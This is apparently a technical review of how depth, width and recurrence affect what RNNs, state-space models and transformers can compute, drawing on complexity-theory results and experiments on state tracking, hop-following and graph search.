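Four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can also simulate any weighted finite automaton, including ordinary finite automata. A weighted automaton's transitions carry numbers that multiply along each path and add up over all paths. Diagonal SSMs need another layer for each level of nested swaps, but four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 are enough at every level if the width can grow with the number of states.

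The construction requires exact arithmetic with long numbers. If every matrix entry is 1, each entry of the product of $n$ matrices is $3^{n-1}$, which takes 157 bits for $n=100$. A model with 16-bit numbers would have to round this.

Multiplying such matrices and testing whether an entry is positive is one of the hardest problems in PNC1, a class thought to lie just above NC1. Merrill and colleagues proved that no linear RNN can solve problems outside PNC1, however many layers it has. A hundred layers may still be able to do more than four, because translating other PNC1 problems into matrices also takes computation.

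### Nonlinear recurrence and its price

A nonlinear RNN can probably compute more with one layer. Suppose a model reads a starting node, a list of arrows between nodes and a target node, and must output whether the arrows lead from the start to the target. Each node has at most one outgoing arrow, and the list is sorted by the node where each arrow begins. With the start 1 and the arrows 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, the model stores 1, replaces it with 3, keeps 3 when it reads 2→5, and then replaces it with 4 and finally 6.

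At each arrow, the model has to compare its state with the input before updating the state, which an affine update can't do. Merrill and colleagues showed that one layer can solve the problem with about $\log n$ bits if the update is a small feedforward network. The problem is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. It remains complete despite the sorting, because one can copy an unsorted graph $n$ times and let every arrow lead into the next copy.

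If the precision may grow as a power of $n$, the same kind of layer can store stacks of symbols in the digits of its numbers and simulate any computer program. It can then solve problems that are complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

| Recurrence | Class it stays in at any fixed depth | Complete problem it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| S4, Mamba | TC0 | none known |
| Permutation-diagonal | NC1 | shuffles of five cups (one layer) |
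| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | products of 3×3 matrices (four layers) |
| Nonlinear, about $\log n$ bits | L | following sorted arrows (one layer) |
| Nonlinear, polynomially many bits | P | simulating programs (one layer) |

Each class contains the one above it. Nobody has proved that any of these containments is strict, so all the apparent advantages in the table depend on conjectures.

Nonlinearity makes an RNN slower to run in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that circuits of depth about $\log n \cdot \log^* n$ can simulate any linear RNN, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times the logarithm must be taken to reach 1. A nonlinear RNN with about $\log n$ bits of precision probably needs depth of order $\log^2 n$. For 64,000 to a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400. By their estimate, when all the models run fully in parallel, a nonlinear RNN is 16 to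 20 times slower than a transformer, and a linear RNN is about 3 times slower. With polynomial precision, circuits whose depth is a power of $\log n$ cannot simulate all nonlinear RNNs unless every problem in P has such circuits.

These are depths of idealized circuits, and actual speed also depends on hardware and memory. But the estimate is consistent with the running time of a recent method that computes a nonlinear RNN through repeated linear approximations, which is of order $\log^2 n$ when the system behaves predictably.

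### Tokens after the input and tokens between inputs

A model can also gain steps by generating tokens and reading them back, as reasoning models do. For SSMs, the timing of these tokens matters a great deal.

Zubić and colleagues proved that their lower bound for function composition doesn't change if the model generates extra tokens after the input. At the end of the input, the last player in the simulation knows the state of every layer. Those states determine everything the model generates next, so she can compute it without another message. The extra tokens may still help with other tasks, but they can't recover information about the tables that the states no longer contain.

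Tokens between the inputs remove the bound altogether. A one-pass streaming algorithm reads its input once, from left to right, and updates a memory of $S$ bits in any way it likes. Zubić and colleagues proved that a single SSM layer can run any deterministic algorithm of this kind if its state has at least $S$ bits and it generates one extra token after each input token. It takes two steps per input token:

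1. The layer reads the input token, leaves its state unchanged and outputs a pair made of the token and the content of its state.
2. The layer reads this pair as its next input, computes the new memory from it and overwrites the state.

An affine update can't depend on the layer's own state, but it can depend on the input in any way. In the second step, the old state is part of the input. In the example with the arrows, the layer holds 1, reads 1→3 and outputs both, then computes 3 from this pair and stores it. In the same way, one layer with a state of order $\log N$ bits can compose any number of functions on $N$ values.

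A streaming algorithm can in turn simulate an $L$-layer SSM with such tokens by storing all the layers' states ($dpL$ bits) and a step counter. With these tokens, another layer therefore adds only memory, and the depth hierarchy disappears.

The construction only doubles the number of steps, but each extra token depends on the state just before it, so a computer can no longer merge the updates in pairs. The layer is in effect a nonlinear RNN and is just as hard to run in parallel. Each extra token is also a vector that holds the whole memory, whereas a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits. Zubić and colleagues don't claim that S4 or Mamba could implement the construction or learn it.

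Reasoning models normally start generating reasoning tokens after the prompt ends, and the lower bound holds in that case. To benefit from these tokens, SSM-based models may need to generate them while still processing the prompt.

### Width against precision

For single layers whose arithmetic wraps around, Zubić and colleagues proved that these extra tokens also make width and precision interchangeable, and that without the tokens, neither can always replace the other.

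The first half is a count of the possible updates. There are $2^{p(w^2+w)}$ affine maps on $w$ numbers of $p$ bits each, and $2^{2wp}$ on one number of $wp$ bits. For example, there are $2^{48}$ maps on two 8-bit numbers and $2^{32}$ on one 16-bit number. If a model can apply any of the $2^{48}$ maps, depending on the token it reads, then a model that stores a single 16-bit number has too few updates to imitate it step by step.

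The second half is a counterexample. One 3-bit number can count modulo 8 by adding 1 at every step. Three 1-bit numbers in one layer can't. One can write an affine map on three bits as a 4×4 matrix $M = I+N$ with arithmetic modulo 2. If eight repetitions lead back to the start, then $M^8=I$, and since squaring modulo 2 has no cross terms, $N^8=0$. For a 4×4 matrix this implies $N^4=0$, and therefore

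$$M^4 = I + N^4 = I,$$

so the map is already back at the start after at most four steps.

Three layers of one bit each can count modulo 8, like the binary counter described earlier, but a single layer with the same three bits cannot. With extra tokens between the inputs, only the total memory $Lwp$ matters, apart from the step counter.

### Chains of thought in transformers

A transformer benefits from tokens after the input too, because attention can still reach every input token. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* shows that a chain of thought makes composition with a late query exponentially easier. This is because two layers of the lookup heads described earlier are enough for a chain of any length if the decoder writes down each intermediate value. At each new position, the first layer fetches whatever is still missing from the address (the starting value or a part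 of the query), and the second layer looks up the next value. In the earlier example with $w_1=2$, the decoder writes 1 and then 4.

How many tokens it takes depends on the task, but for some tasks the number has to grow with the input. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that TC0 circuits can reach on it. Running a transformer a fixed number of times is itself a TC0 computation. A model that writes ten tokens, however long the input, therefore can't exceed the ceiling. (The alternative for the five cups is a number of layers that grows with $\log n$.)

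For even shuffles of five cups, which form a group of 60 elements, the ceiling on accuracy is 1/60, the same as guessing. This result must assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, because proving it without that assumption would prove that they differ, which is still a conjecture. If the precision is constant, the relevant circuits have no majority gates, so the model provably cannot compute even a function as simple as parity.

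The definition implies that a trained model's accuracy drops to the ceiling or below if someone replaces its chain with filler tokens, a copy of the question or anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's content. Any imitations of the chains that a TC0 procedure writes must also differ from the real chains, in total variation distance, by at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is 90% accurate on even shuffles of five cups, that distance is at least about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

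All these statements are asymptotic, so a given model may still do well on short inputs without a chain. He and colleagues trained small transformers on group products of 8 to 128 elements. Without a chain, the models were accurate up to a length that increased with the number of layers. Models trained to write every intermediate product solved the task at all lengths, but models whose chains had fewer steps than the input had elements did not.

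When He and colleagues erased the chains of these models, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they did the same to open reasoning models, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain.

These drops alone don't prove that the problems need serial computation. Nobody knows the ceilings of the mathematics benchmarks. The small transformers also fell to chance accuracy on groups whose ceiling is above chance, probably because they had never learned to answer without a chain.

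## Experiments with trained recurrent and state-space models

Whether training finds the weights that a construction requires depends heavily on the task. Linear RNNs trained on delayed copying come close to their proven limits. Two-layer diagonal SSMs can in principle track the shuffles of three cups, but ordinary training has failed to produce models that do.

### Delayed copying

Lizaire and colleagues trained linear RNNs to output the input from eight steps earlier. Each input was a vector of five random numbers, and the training set had 10,000 sequences of 16 inputs.

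One can calculate in advance how large the networks must be. The algebraic bound for single numbers extends to vectors of five numbers, so $L$ layers of width $n$ reach a delay of $p$ steps only if $L(n-5) \ge 5p$. For $p=8$, the width must be at least $5+40/L$. Without the readout, the network has $(2L-1)n^2+(L+5)n$ parameters.

| Layers | Smallest width | Total units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
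| 1 | 45 | 45 | 2,295 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 2,050 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | 1,710 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 1,630 |

The deepest network needs the narrowest layers and the fewest parameters, but the most units. The trained networks followed this pattern. When Lizaire and colleagues plotted the error against width, deeper networks reached zero first. Against the total number of units the order reversed, and against the number of parameters the deeper networks were ahead again. (The bound is for inputs of any length. On sequences of only 16 inputs, deep networks could manage with somewhat narrower layers.)

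The next experiment used a nonlinear target and networks with tanh between layers but a linear recurrence within each layer. When the target was $\sin(3x_t)$, which requires no memory, two-layer networks reached zero error with the fewest parameters. When it was $\sin(3x_{t-4})$, which requires remembering the input from four steps earlier, eight-layer networks needed the fewest parameters. The delay worsened performance at every depth, but more so for networks with one or two layers than for those with four or eight. Depth thus saved parameters when the task required memory, which is consistent with the linear theory.

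### Parity over twenty steps

For parity, Lizaire and colleagues used sequences of 20 vectors, each with five entries of 1 or −1, so the network had to track five separate parities. A one-layer network with fewer than 20 units learned the task when tanh was applied at every time step. With tanh only between layers, networks with one or two layers failed, but those with four or eight came close to zero error once they had more than about 50 units per layer.

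The paper presents this as support for its theorem that networks with nonlinearities only between layers cannot do such tracking at any fixed depth. But the theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, and at length 20 the deeper networks nearly succeeded.

Even one layer could do the task at this length. Its units would each count the −1s with a different offset, so that their steep tanh functions switch at successive counts. About 20 of these functions would add up to an answer that alternates between 1 and −1, so five parities would take around 100 units. The shallow networks were therefore either too narrow or badly trained. The experiment still shows that a nonlinearity along time makes parity much easier to learn.

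### More layers for longer shuffles

The best-known experiment on depth and state tracking comes from the 2024 paper *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. It compared three groups with 60 elements each, so that the number of different tokens was the same: addition modulo 60, the even shuffles of five cups ($A_5$), and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which combines the even shuffles of four cups with addition modulo 5. After every token, the model had to output the product so far. The researchers trained models on longer and longer sequences and recorded the smallest number of layers a model needed to get more than 90% of the test sequences entirely right.

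A one-layer RNN passed at every length tested, on all three groups. So did a one-layer SSM with a full, input-dependent transition matrix, which was initialized close to the identity so that the model would keep its state early in training. On the two groups where order matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more and more layers as the sequences grew. The transformer never needed fewer layers than S4 or Mamba, and often needed more.

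The researchers had expected this for $A_5$. The result for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ was more puzzling, because constant-depth threshold circuits can track that group. The researchers suggested that either these models cannot represent a fixed-depth solution, or they can but training does not find it. For Mamba, the first explanation is correct, because the earlier theorem shows that non-negative factors rule out all group tracking.

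The same theorem, however, implies that Mamba can't do addition modulo 60 in general. Mamba still passed the test on this task, and the paper doesn't report a growing depth for that group. The test sequences were as long as the training sequences, so Mamba may have used a shortcut that works at that length but fails at longer ones.

### Testing beyond the training length

Shakerinava and colleagues designed their experiment to expose such shortcuts. They trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens, beginning with length 2, and tested on sequences of up to 1,000. For each model and group, they reported the longest length, from 100 upward, at which accuracy was above 90%. They tried three state sizes (32, 64 and 128), three learning rates and three learning-rate schedules, with three random seeds for each setting, and kept the best seed, so each result draws on up to 81 runs.

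In the table below, the first number in each cell is for one layer and the second for two. A dash means no run reached 90% at length 100 or beyond, though the model may have done well on shorter sequences. Negative Mamba is Mamba with factors between −1 and 1. The simple AUSSM leaves out the parts not needed for groups.

| Group | Negative Mamba | AUSSM | Simple AUSSM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
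| $C_2$ (parity) | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 200 | 160 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_6$ | – / – | 940 / 100 | 240 / 240 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_{24}$ | – / – | 260 / 160 | 240 / 300 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_{60}$ | – / – | 240 / – | 300 / 260 | – / – |
| $C_2 \times C_4$ | – / 360 | 200 / – | 140 / 160 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_3 \times C_6$ | – / – | 200 / 200 | 500 / 260 | – / – |
| $S_3$ | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1000 / 1000 |
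| $A_4$ | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1000 / 1000 |
| $A_5$ | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

Ordinary Mamba failed on every group at both depths, as it must.

The Negative Mamba column also agrees with the theorems in every row. Every group it failed on at both depths involves counting modulo 3, which is impossible with real factors. Two layers can count modulo 4 like a binary counter, and they reached length 360 on $C_2 \times C_4$, which combines a parity with a count modulo 4. This is the only result in the table where a second layer clearly gave a model a new ability that it learned to use in training.

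The results in the two AUSSM columns are less encouraging. With one layer, both versions learned all six Abelian groups to some length beyond 100. With two layers, they can also represent $S_3$ and $A_4$, but neither version learned either group.

Adding a layer even made the full AUSSM worse. Its range fell from 1,000 to 200 on parity and from 940 to 100 on $C_6$, and it failed completely on $C_{60}$ and $C_2 \times C_4$. A second layer can't reduce what the model is able to compute, because it could pass on the first layer's output unchanged. Shakerinava and colleagues call the two failures anomalies, but the shorter ranges on three other groups suggest that the two-layer AUSSM was harder to train.

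A dash alone doesn't show whether a model cannot represent a group or only failed to learn it. A single nonlinear recurrent layer can represent any of these groups, and a one-layer RNN learned $A_5$ in the 2024 experiment. In this experiment, the RNN failed on $A_5$, as did the diagonal SSMs, which cannot represent it.

The RNN also failed on $C_{60}$, and the paper suggests the group's size as the likely reason. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the RNN learned $C_{24}$ but failed on $C_3 \times C_6$, which has only 18 elements.

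The paper's text and table disagree on one of these results. According to the text, the two-layer RNN struggled on $C_{60}$ and $A_4$, but the table shows it reaching 1,000 on $A_4$ and failing on $C_3 \times C_6$ instead. The error seems more likely to be in the text, since the one-layer RNN also failed on $C_3 \times C_6$. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions about SSMs, and the one-layer RNN learned $A_4$ in any case.

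### Starting next to the answer

The two-layer model failed on three cups, perhaps because it could not represent the hand-built solution. The theorem allows arbitrary functions for the factors and readouts, while a real AUSSM layer computes them in a particular way. The model was wide enough, since the solution needs only one real and one complex number.

Shakerinava and colleagues found evidence against this by starting an AUSSM near the hand-built weights for $S_3$ and then training it as usual. If the start was close enough, the model learned the task and remained accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. So good weights exist for the actual model, and gradient descent stays near them if it starts close enough, but it doesn't reach them from an ordinary random start. They contrast this with transformers, for which Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin had found that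 the solutions to some tasks are isolated points in the space of weights, so even a nearby start may not help.

When training from random weights fails, the model may have no solution, or the solution may just be hard to find. Researchers can often tell which by starting training near a known solution. This takes little compute and deserves wider use.

### Almost exact solutions

The theorems require a model to be correct at every sequence length. Most of the successful SSMs in the table were correct only up to some length, which suggests that they had learned a slightly inaccurate version of the correct method.

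For addition modulo 60, neighbouring states are 6 degrees apart on the circle, so the model gives a wrong answer once its total error exceeds 3 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for parity. Errors of 0.0125 degrees per token add up to 3 degrees after 240 tokens if they all go in the same direction. The one-layer AUSSM fits this explanation, with ranges of 1,000, 940, 260 and 240 for $C_2$, $C_6$, $C_{24}$ and $C_{60}$. But the simple AUSSM did worst on parity and better on $C_{60}$, so inaccurate angles can't be the only cause.

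Results also vary by chance between training runs. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports averages over three seeds for a recurrent transformer variant whose eight layers are divided in different ways. On a task with five possible answers, one version averaged 40% accuracy at length 127, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. By length 255, every model performed at chance. With that much variation, the best of three seeds can differ greatly from the average, and Shakerinava and colleagues reported the best. This makes the failures on $S_3$ and $A_4$ more convincing, because even the best run failed, but it doesn't show how often another run would reach 360 on $C_2 \times C_4$.

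The choice of tokens can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. When each token swapped two of the five cups, the version with an even 4+4 division still got 97% of the final arrangements right after 256 operations, compared with less than 1% for an ordinary transformer. When each token was an arbitrary shuffle, every model got between 0.7% and 1.4% right at that length, compared with 0.8% for guessing among the 120 arrangements.

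In most of these experiments, the model is trained on the correct state after every token, which real text seldom supplies. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns shuffles into transcripts of a programming session, where commands change the variables and occasional print statements show their values. Linear RNNs capable of state tracking also did well on these transcripts, and transformers still failed. But when some of the actions were hidden, so that the state between print statements could not be known for certain, linear RNNs could do worse than nonlinear ones.

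### Text and long sequences

Outside synthetic tasks, nobody knows exactly what depth a task requires. Experiments can only show whether more layers help, and at what cost.

Lizaire and colleagues trained character-level language models on tiny Shakespeare, a data set of 40,000 lines, using sequences of 64 characters. Among ordinary RNNs with tanh at every step, deeper networks almost always did better, both at equal width and at equal parameter count. Networks that also multiply their state by the input improved with a second layer, but going from two layers to four helped little. The researchers had not finely tuned the rank of these networks, and the larger ones needed slower training to stay stable. They also trained S4 models with up to eight layers. Adding layers helped when the number of features per layer was held fixed, but not when the total number of parameters was.

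RNNs trained on Shakespeare gave results similar to those of RNNs trained on delayed copying, so the paper suggests that language modelling involves memorization, or something else that benefits from depth in the same way. This is only a guess, because each added layer also lets a nonlinear RNN compute more complex functions, and the text experiment, unlike the sine experiment, had no memory-free version for comparison.

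They also trained S4 on four tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark with long inputs. As they added layers, they reduced the number of features per layer to keep the parameter count nearly constant. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Layers | Retrieval | Images | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.858 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.615 | 0.933 |
| 6 | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.616 | 0.962 |
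| 8 | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.615 | 0.967 |

In Pathfinder, the model reads a picture pixel by pixel and decides whether a line connects two points. Going from two layers to eight removed more than three quarters of its errors. Depth made no difference in Retrieval, where the model decides whether two documents are related. Accuracy on ListOps (nested operations on lists of digits) stopped improving at three layers, and accuracy on image classification peaked at six.

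Lizaire and colleagues attribute the contrast to memory. Retrieval needs only a compressed summary of each document, while Pathfinder requires the model to store all the paths in the picture. The models' state sizes are consistent with this explanation. The eight-layer Pathfinder model has 112,640 state coordinates (64 for each of 220 features in each layer), compared with 61,952 for the two-layer model. The Retrieval model's state also roughly doubled, from 3,568 to 7,072, but this did not help.

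But the eight-layer model also applies four times as many nonlinear steps between layers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Giving the two-layer model a larger state per feature could separate them. The comparison may also favour six layers a little, because the other training settings came from the original S4 models, which had six. The difference between six and eight layers on Pathfinder is half a percentage point, which is too small to mean much without knowing how much results vary between runs.

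### Function composition

The communication bounds for SSMs are harder to test. Zubić and colleagues ran no experiments. They leave open whether standard training can teach Mamba-style models to compose $K$ functions when $K$ is close to the number of layers, and how much data that would take. They propose testing this by varying the chain's length relative to the model's depth.

We would learn about training from such a test but very little about the theorem, because its lower bound applies only to tables far larger than the few dozen entries a laboratory model would probably be given. The same was true of the hybrids that Eitan and colleagues trained.

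Training will probably be difficult because a higher layer in the pipeline of lookups receives the wrong value to look up until all the layers below it work correctly, so it has little to learn from. Training on chains of one function, then two, and so on might help, as might providing intermediate answers. Starting some runs near the constructed weights, as Shakerinava and colleagues did for three cups, would also be informative, if a Mamba-style layer can approximate those weights.

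## Experiments with transformers trained on tasks graded by depth

Trained transformers have matched the predictions of the depth theorems more closely than diagonal SSMs have. On several tasks, their accuracy rises sharply at about the predicted number of layers.

### Alternating blocks

Yang and colleagues tested their hierarchy by training transformers to predict, after each letter of a string in the block language $L_k$, whether the string could end there. By their theorem, this task takes $k-2$ layers.

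The transformers had one to ten layers and no position encodings. Each language had 800 training strings of 201 to 250 letters, with block boundaries at random places, and test strings of up to 400 letters. The experiments covered widths of 256 and 512 and two learning rates. Training stopped after 25 passes through the data, or earlier if the model got all 200 validation strings right. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

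The table gives the percentage of correct strings, with one row for each number of layers and one column for each language. Bold marks the predicted minimum depth.

| Layers | $L_3$ | $L_4$ | $L_5$ | $L_6$ | $L_7$ | $L_8$ | $L_9$ | $L_{10}$ | $L_{11}$ | $L_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **100** | 22 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | **100** | 51 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
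| 3 | 100 | 100 | **100** | 37 | 20 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** | 49 | 52 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | **100** | 75 | 29 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **95** | 66 | 49 | 11 | 4 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **95** | 77 | 46 | 21 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | **96** | 31 | 30 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 96 | **96** | 27 |
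| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98 | 89 | **62** |

Adding a second layer raises accuracy on $L_4$ from 22% to 100%, and adding a third raises accuracy on $L_5$ from 51% to 100%. Of the 55 results at or above the predicted depth, 42 are 100% and two are below 93%. No result below the predicted depth exceeds 77%.

The prediction fails most clearly on $L_{12}$, where ten layers should be enough but reach only 62% accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that width, the variety of the training data and the training dynamics of deep models may matter. Training is probably part of the problem, because adding a layer sometimes lowers accuracy even though it can't reduce what a model is able to compute. On $L_{11}$, accuracy drops from 46% with seven layers to 31% with eight. The experiments stop at ten layers, so we don't know whether an eleventh would have helped with $L_{12}$.

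The partial successes below the predicted depth don't contradict the theorem, which only says that a shallow model must fail on some strings. They may not reflect any grasp of the order of the blocks either. On $L_4$, the model has to tell the second block of b's from the first. One layer can count letters, so it could simply answer "yes" at every b after the 150th letter. That rule gets a string entirely right if exactly two of the three block boundaries come before letter 150. For a string of $n$ letters and $x = 150/n$, the probability of this is

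$$3x^2(1-x),$$

which is 44% for 225 letters and 29% for 375. The one-layer model's 22% is no better than this crude rule. If shallow models use shortcuts of this kind, their scores should fall as the test strings get longer. Yang and colleagues don't specify in their main text which test length the grid shows.

### Following hops

Sanford and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern for the $k$-hop task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens. The first token gave the number of hops, from 0 to 16, and the rest was a random string over four letters with no letter appearing twice in a row. Each model was trained on about 3.2 million sequences, with all 17 hop counts learned together.

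Models with two layers learned one hop but got at least 10% of the answers wrong on any larger number of hops. Models with three layers followed up to two hops with less than 1% error. Those with four layers did well up to four hops, those with five up to eight, and those with six up to sixteen, the most hops in the experiment. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow.

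Sanford and colleagues say this exactly matches their formula of $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, but it matches only when $k$ is a power of two. Because the formula rounds down, it predicts that three layers are enough for three hops and four layers for seven, but the trained models failed in both cases. Their limits instead fit $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil+2$, the depth that pointer doubling alone gives.

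The attention patterns also suggest that the models had learned pointer doubling. On one example, in a six-layer model following 16 hops, the heads the researchers plotted for layers 2 to 6 attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. Pure doubling would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a four-layer model given the 16-hop task, the heads beyond the second layer showed no such pattern.

That four-layer model still did better than chance. It got 61% of the answers wrong, compared with 75% for guessing among four letters. Sanford and colleagues offer two explanations for such partial success:

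- The width of 128 was larger than the number of tokens, so one position could store much of the input and leave some of the work to the feedforward network.
- With only four letters, the model doesn't have to look far back. A hop goes back three positions on average, so four hops cover only about twelve.

Width could partly replace depth here. Doubling the width and the number of heads improved performance about as much as adding a layer, but it added far more parameters. The wide two-layer model had about 1.6 million, compared with 0.6 million for the narrow three-layer model.

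### Searching a graph

*What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (Chen and Zou, 2024) studies four tasks of increasing difficulty, using transformers without feedforward networks. One attention layer can memorize the labels of fixed sequences. Two layers are needed to find the answer to a question in a list of question–answer pairs, or to recognize a pattern, such as "the first and third symbols are equal", in unfamiliar symbols. Three layers are enough for a task that combines these two, though Chen and Zou say only that it *may* need three. Their experiments agreed with these theoretical results.

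In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi extended this line of work to depth-first search in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. The model receives a list of directed edges, a starting node and a target, then writes down the nodes it visits, one token at a time. From each node it moves to an unvisited child, or back to the parent if no unvisited child remains.

One layer needs a very large width even to find a node's child in a graph. Suppose the input lists $M$ edges and a query node that has exactly one outgoing edge, and the model must name the node that edge leads to. The source and target of each edge are separate tokens, so the last token's weighted sum over the target tokens is the same whichever source matches the query. That sum must therefore carry information about all $M$ targets, which requires the product of heads, width and precision, $Hdp$, to be at least of order $M$. For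 dense graphs with $N$ nodes, $M$ is of order $N^2$.

Two layers can do the entire search with $Hdp$ of order $N\log N$. The first layer copies each edge's source to the token that holds its target. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to every child of the current node and cancels the nodes already visited. The other head finds the parent by adding the origin of every move into the current node and subtracting the destination of every move out of it.

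For example, suppose the edges are 5→1, 1→2 and 1→3, and the model has visited 5, 1, 2 and then 1 again. The first head leaves only node 3. In the second head, the move from 5 to 1 adds 5, the move from 1 to 2 subtracts 2, and the return to 1 adds 2 back, which leaves only the parent, 5. Children score higher than parents, so the model goes to 3.

This depth separation applies to width and precision but not to parameter count or running time, since both models use matrices with about $N^2$ entries and read about $N^2$ tokens on a dense graph.

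More layers let the model look ahead. With $k \ge 3$ layers, it can check before each move whether an unvisited child leads to the target within

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps of the current node. This is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 129 for ten. Each layer after the setup doubles the radius by combining the sets of nodes reachable from each node, much like the path-doubling construction for graph connectivity.

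However, Ma and Sojoudi give only a construction and don't prove that fewer layers would fail, so the result is not a strict depth hierarchy. The construction also needs attention without a causal mask, whereas an ordinary decoder uses one. Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a faster search either, because the short path to the target may run through nodes that the model has already visited and can't enter again.

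Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can learn the two-layer search. The training data consist of a single small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. Because of this symmetry, eight numbers are enough to describe how the model changes during training. The model's loss on every graph with $N$ nodes, including graphs of quite different shapes, falls at least as fast as a constant times $t^{-(N-1)/N}$, where $t$ is training time. In tests on 300 random graphs with 16 nodes, the measured rates matched the predicted ones.

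The theorem leaves out much of what makes ordinary training hard. The first layer is fixed in advance, and training changes only the matrices that determine where the second layer attends. These matrices also need suitable initial values, because if all their entries start equal, the head that finds the parent never becomes active under a common convention for the derivative of ReLU. The result shows that training can complete a two-layer solution, but not that it would learn both layers from scratch.

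### Depth and the length of the training strings

A model that learns its task on short strings may still fail on longer ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) ask how long the training strings must be to prevent this. They study transformers that have no position encodings and round every number, including the sums inside attention. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. If two such transformers differ on any string, they differ on one no longer than the longest chain of states in an automaton that compares them.

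For models with at most $L$ layers and an alphabet of $s$ letters, that length is at most

$$\binom{rL+s}{s}.$$

Here $r$ is a constant that depends on the number format. It is one more than the number of equal positive terms that a sum can include before it might overflow. With two letters, the bound grows with the square of the depth. A second bound grows linearly with depth but exponentially with the width of each head.

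The required training length must grow with depth. Henry and colleagues built a model with $2m$ layers that outputs 1 only at the $m$-th letter, by moving a marker forward one position with every two layers. On strings shorter than $m$ letters, its outputs are the same as those of a model that always outputs 0. A 64-layer model therefore needs training strings of at least 32 letters. The upper bound is far less practical. If sums of 16-bit floating-point numbers were exact until they overflowed, $r$ would be about $10^{12}$, and the bound for ten layers and two letters would exceed $10^{25}$ letters. Henry and colleagues present their results as growth rates, not as usable numbers.

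When attention computes exact sums, as in C-RASP, there is a computable bound on the training length for one layer. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no such bound exists for two or more layers, so no algorithm can work out from a model's size how long the training strings must be. For the models that round everything, the same paper gives an exponential bound and shows that it is optimal. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reduces the bound to a polynomial by measuring strings in compressed form, where a run of a thousand a's counts as a short expression.

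Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary 32-bit transformers, including some on a version of the block task. After each letter, the model had to report whether the string started with a and had at least $k$ blocks so far. They used 256 training strings and ten random seeds, and kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Six-layer models needed longer training strings as $k$ rose from 4 to 7. Model depth had a less consistent effect. Extra layers sometimes helped on the block task but clearly hurt when the task was to check whether every letter of the alphabet had appeared, which one layer can do.

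No model with fewer than $k-1$ layers fitted the training strings perfectly. The paper gives the minimum depth as $k-1$ in one place and as $k$ in another, but the second figure is for recognizing *exactly* $k$ blocks. For at least $k$ blocks, with $k \ge 3$, $k-1$ layers are enough, because two levels of counting can check that the string starts with a, and the model then only has to find $k-1$ alternating letters starting with b. The trained models therefore failed at the depths where the theory predicts failure.

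### Why transformers seem to do better than state-space models

Transformers in these studies often learned a solution with the fewest layers theory allows, or close to it. Two-layer diagonal SSMs can track shuffles of three cups, but those that Shakerinava and colleagues trained from ordinary starting weights never learned to.

The choice of task probably explains much of this difference. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, where both kinds of model were trained on the same group tasks, transformers did no better than S4 and Mamba.

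Shuffles also leave less room for approximation than blocks, because replacing one shuffle with another changes every later answer, while moving a block boundary by one letter changes at most one of the model's answers. A rough rule can therefore get many block strings right and provide a starting point for training to improve, as the letter-counting rule for $L_4$ does. The $k$-hop models were also trained on one and two hops alongside sixteen, which helped further.

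This can't be the whole explanation, because tracking three cups also rewards partial progress. A first layer that tracks only whether the number of swaps is odd or even would narrow the six possible arrangements to three, and single-layer diagonal SSMs do learn parity. The SSM test wasn't much harsher in length, either. The SSMs had trained on up to 60 tokens and failed at 100, a proportional increase similar to the one from 250 to 400 letters that the transformers managed on the easier block languages. Stacked rotations may also be hard to train together.

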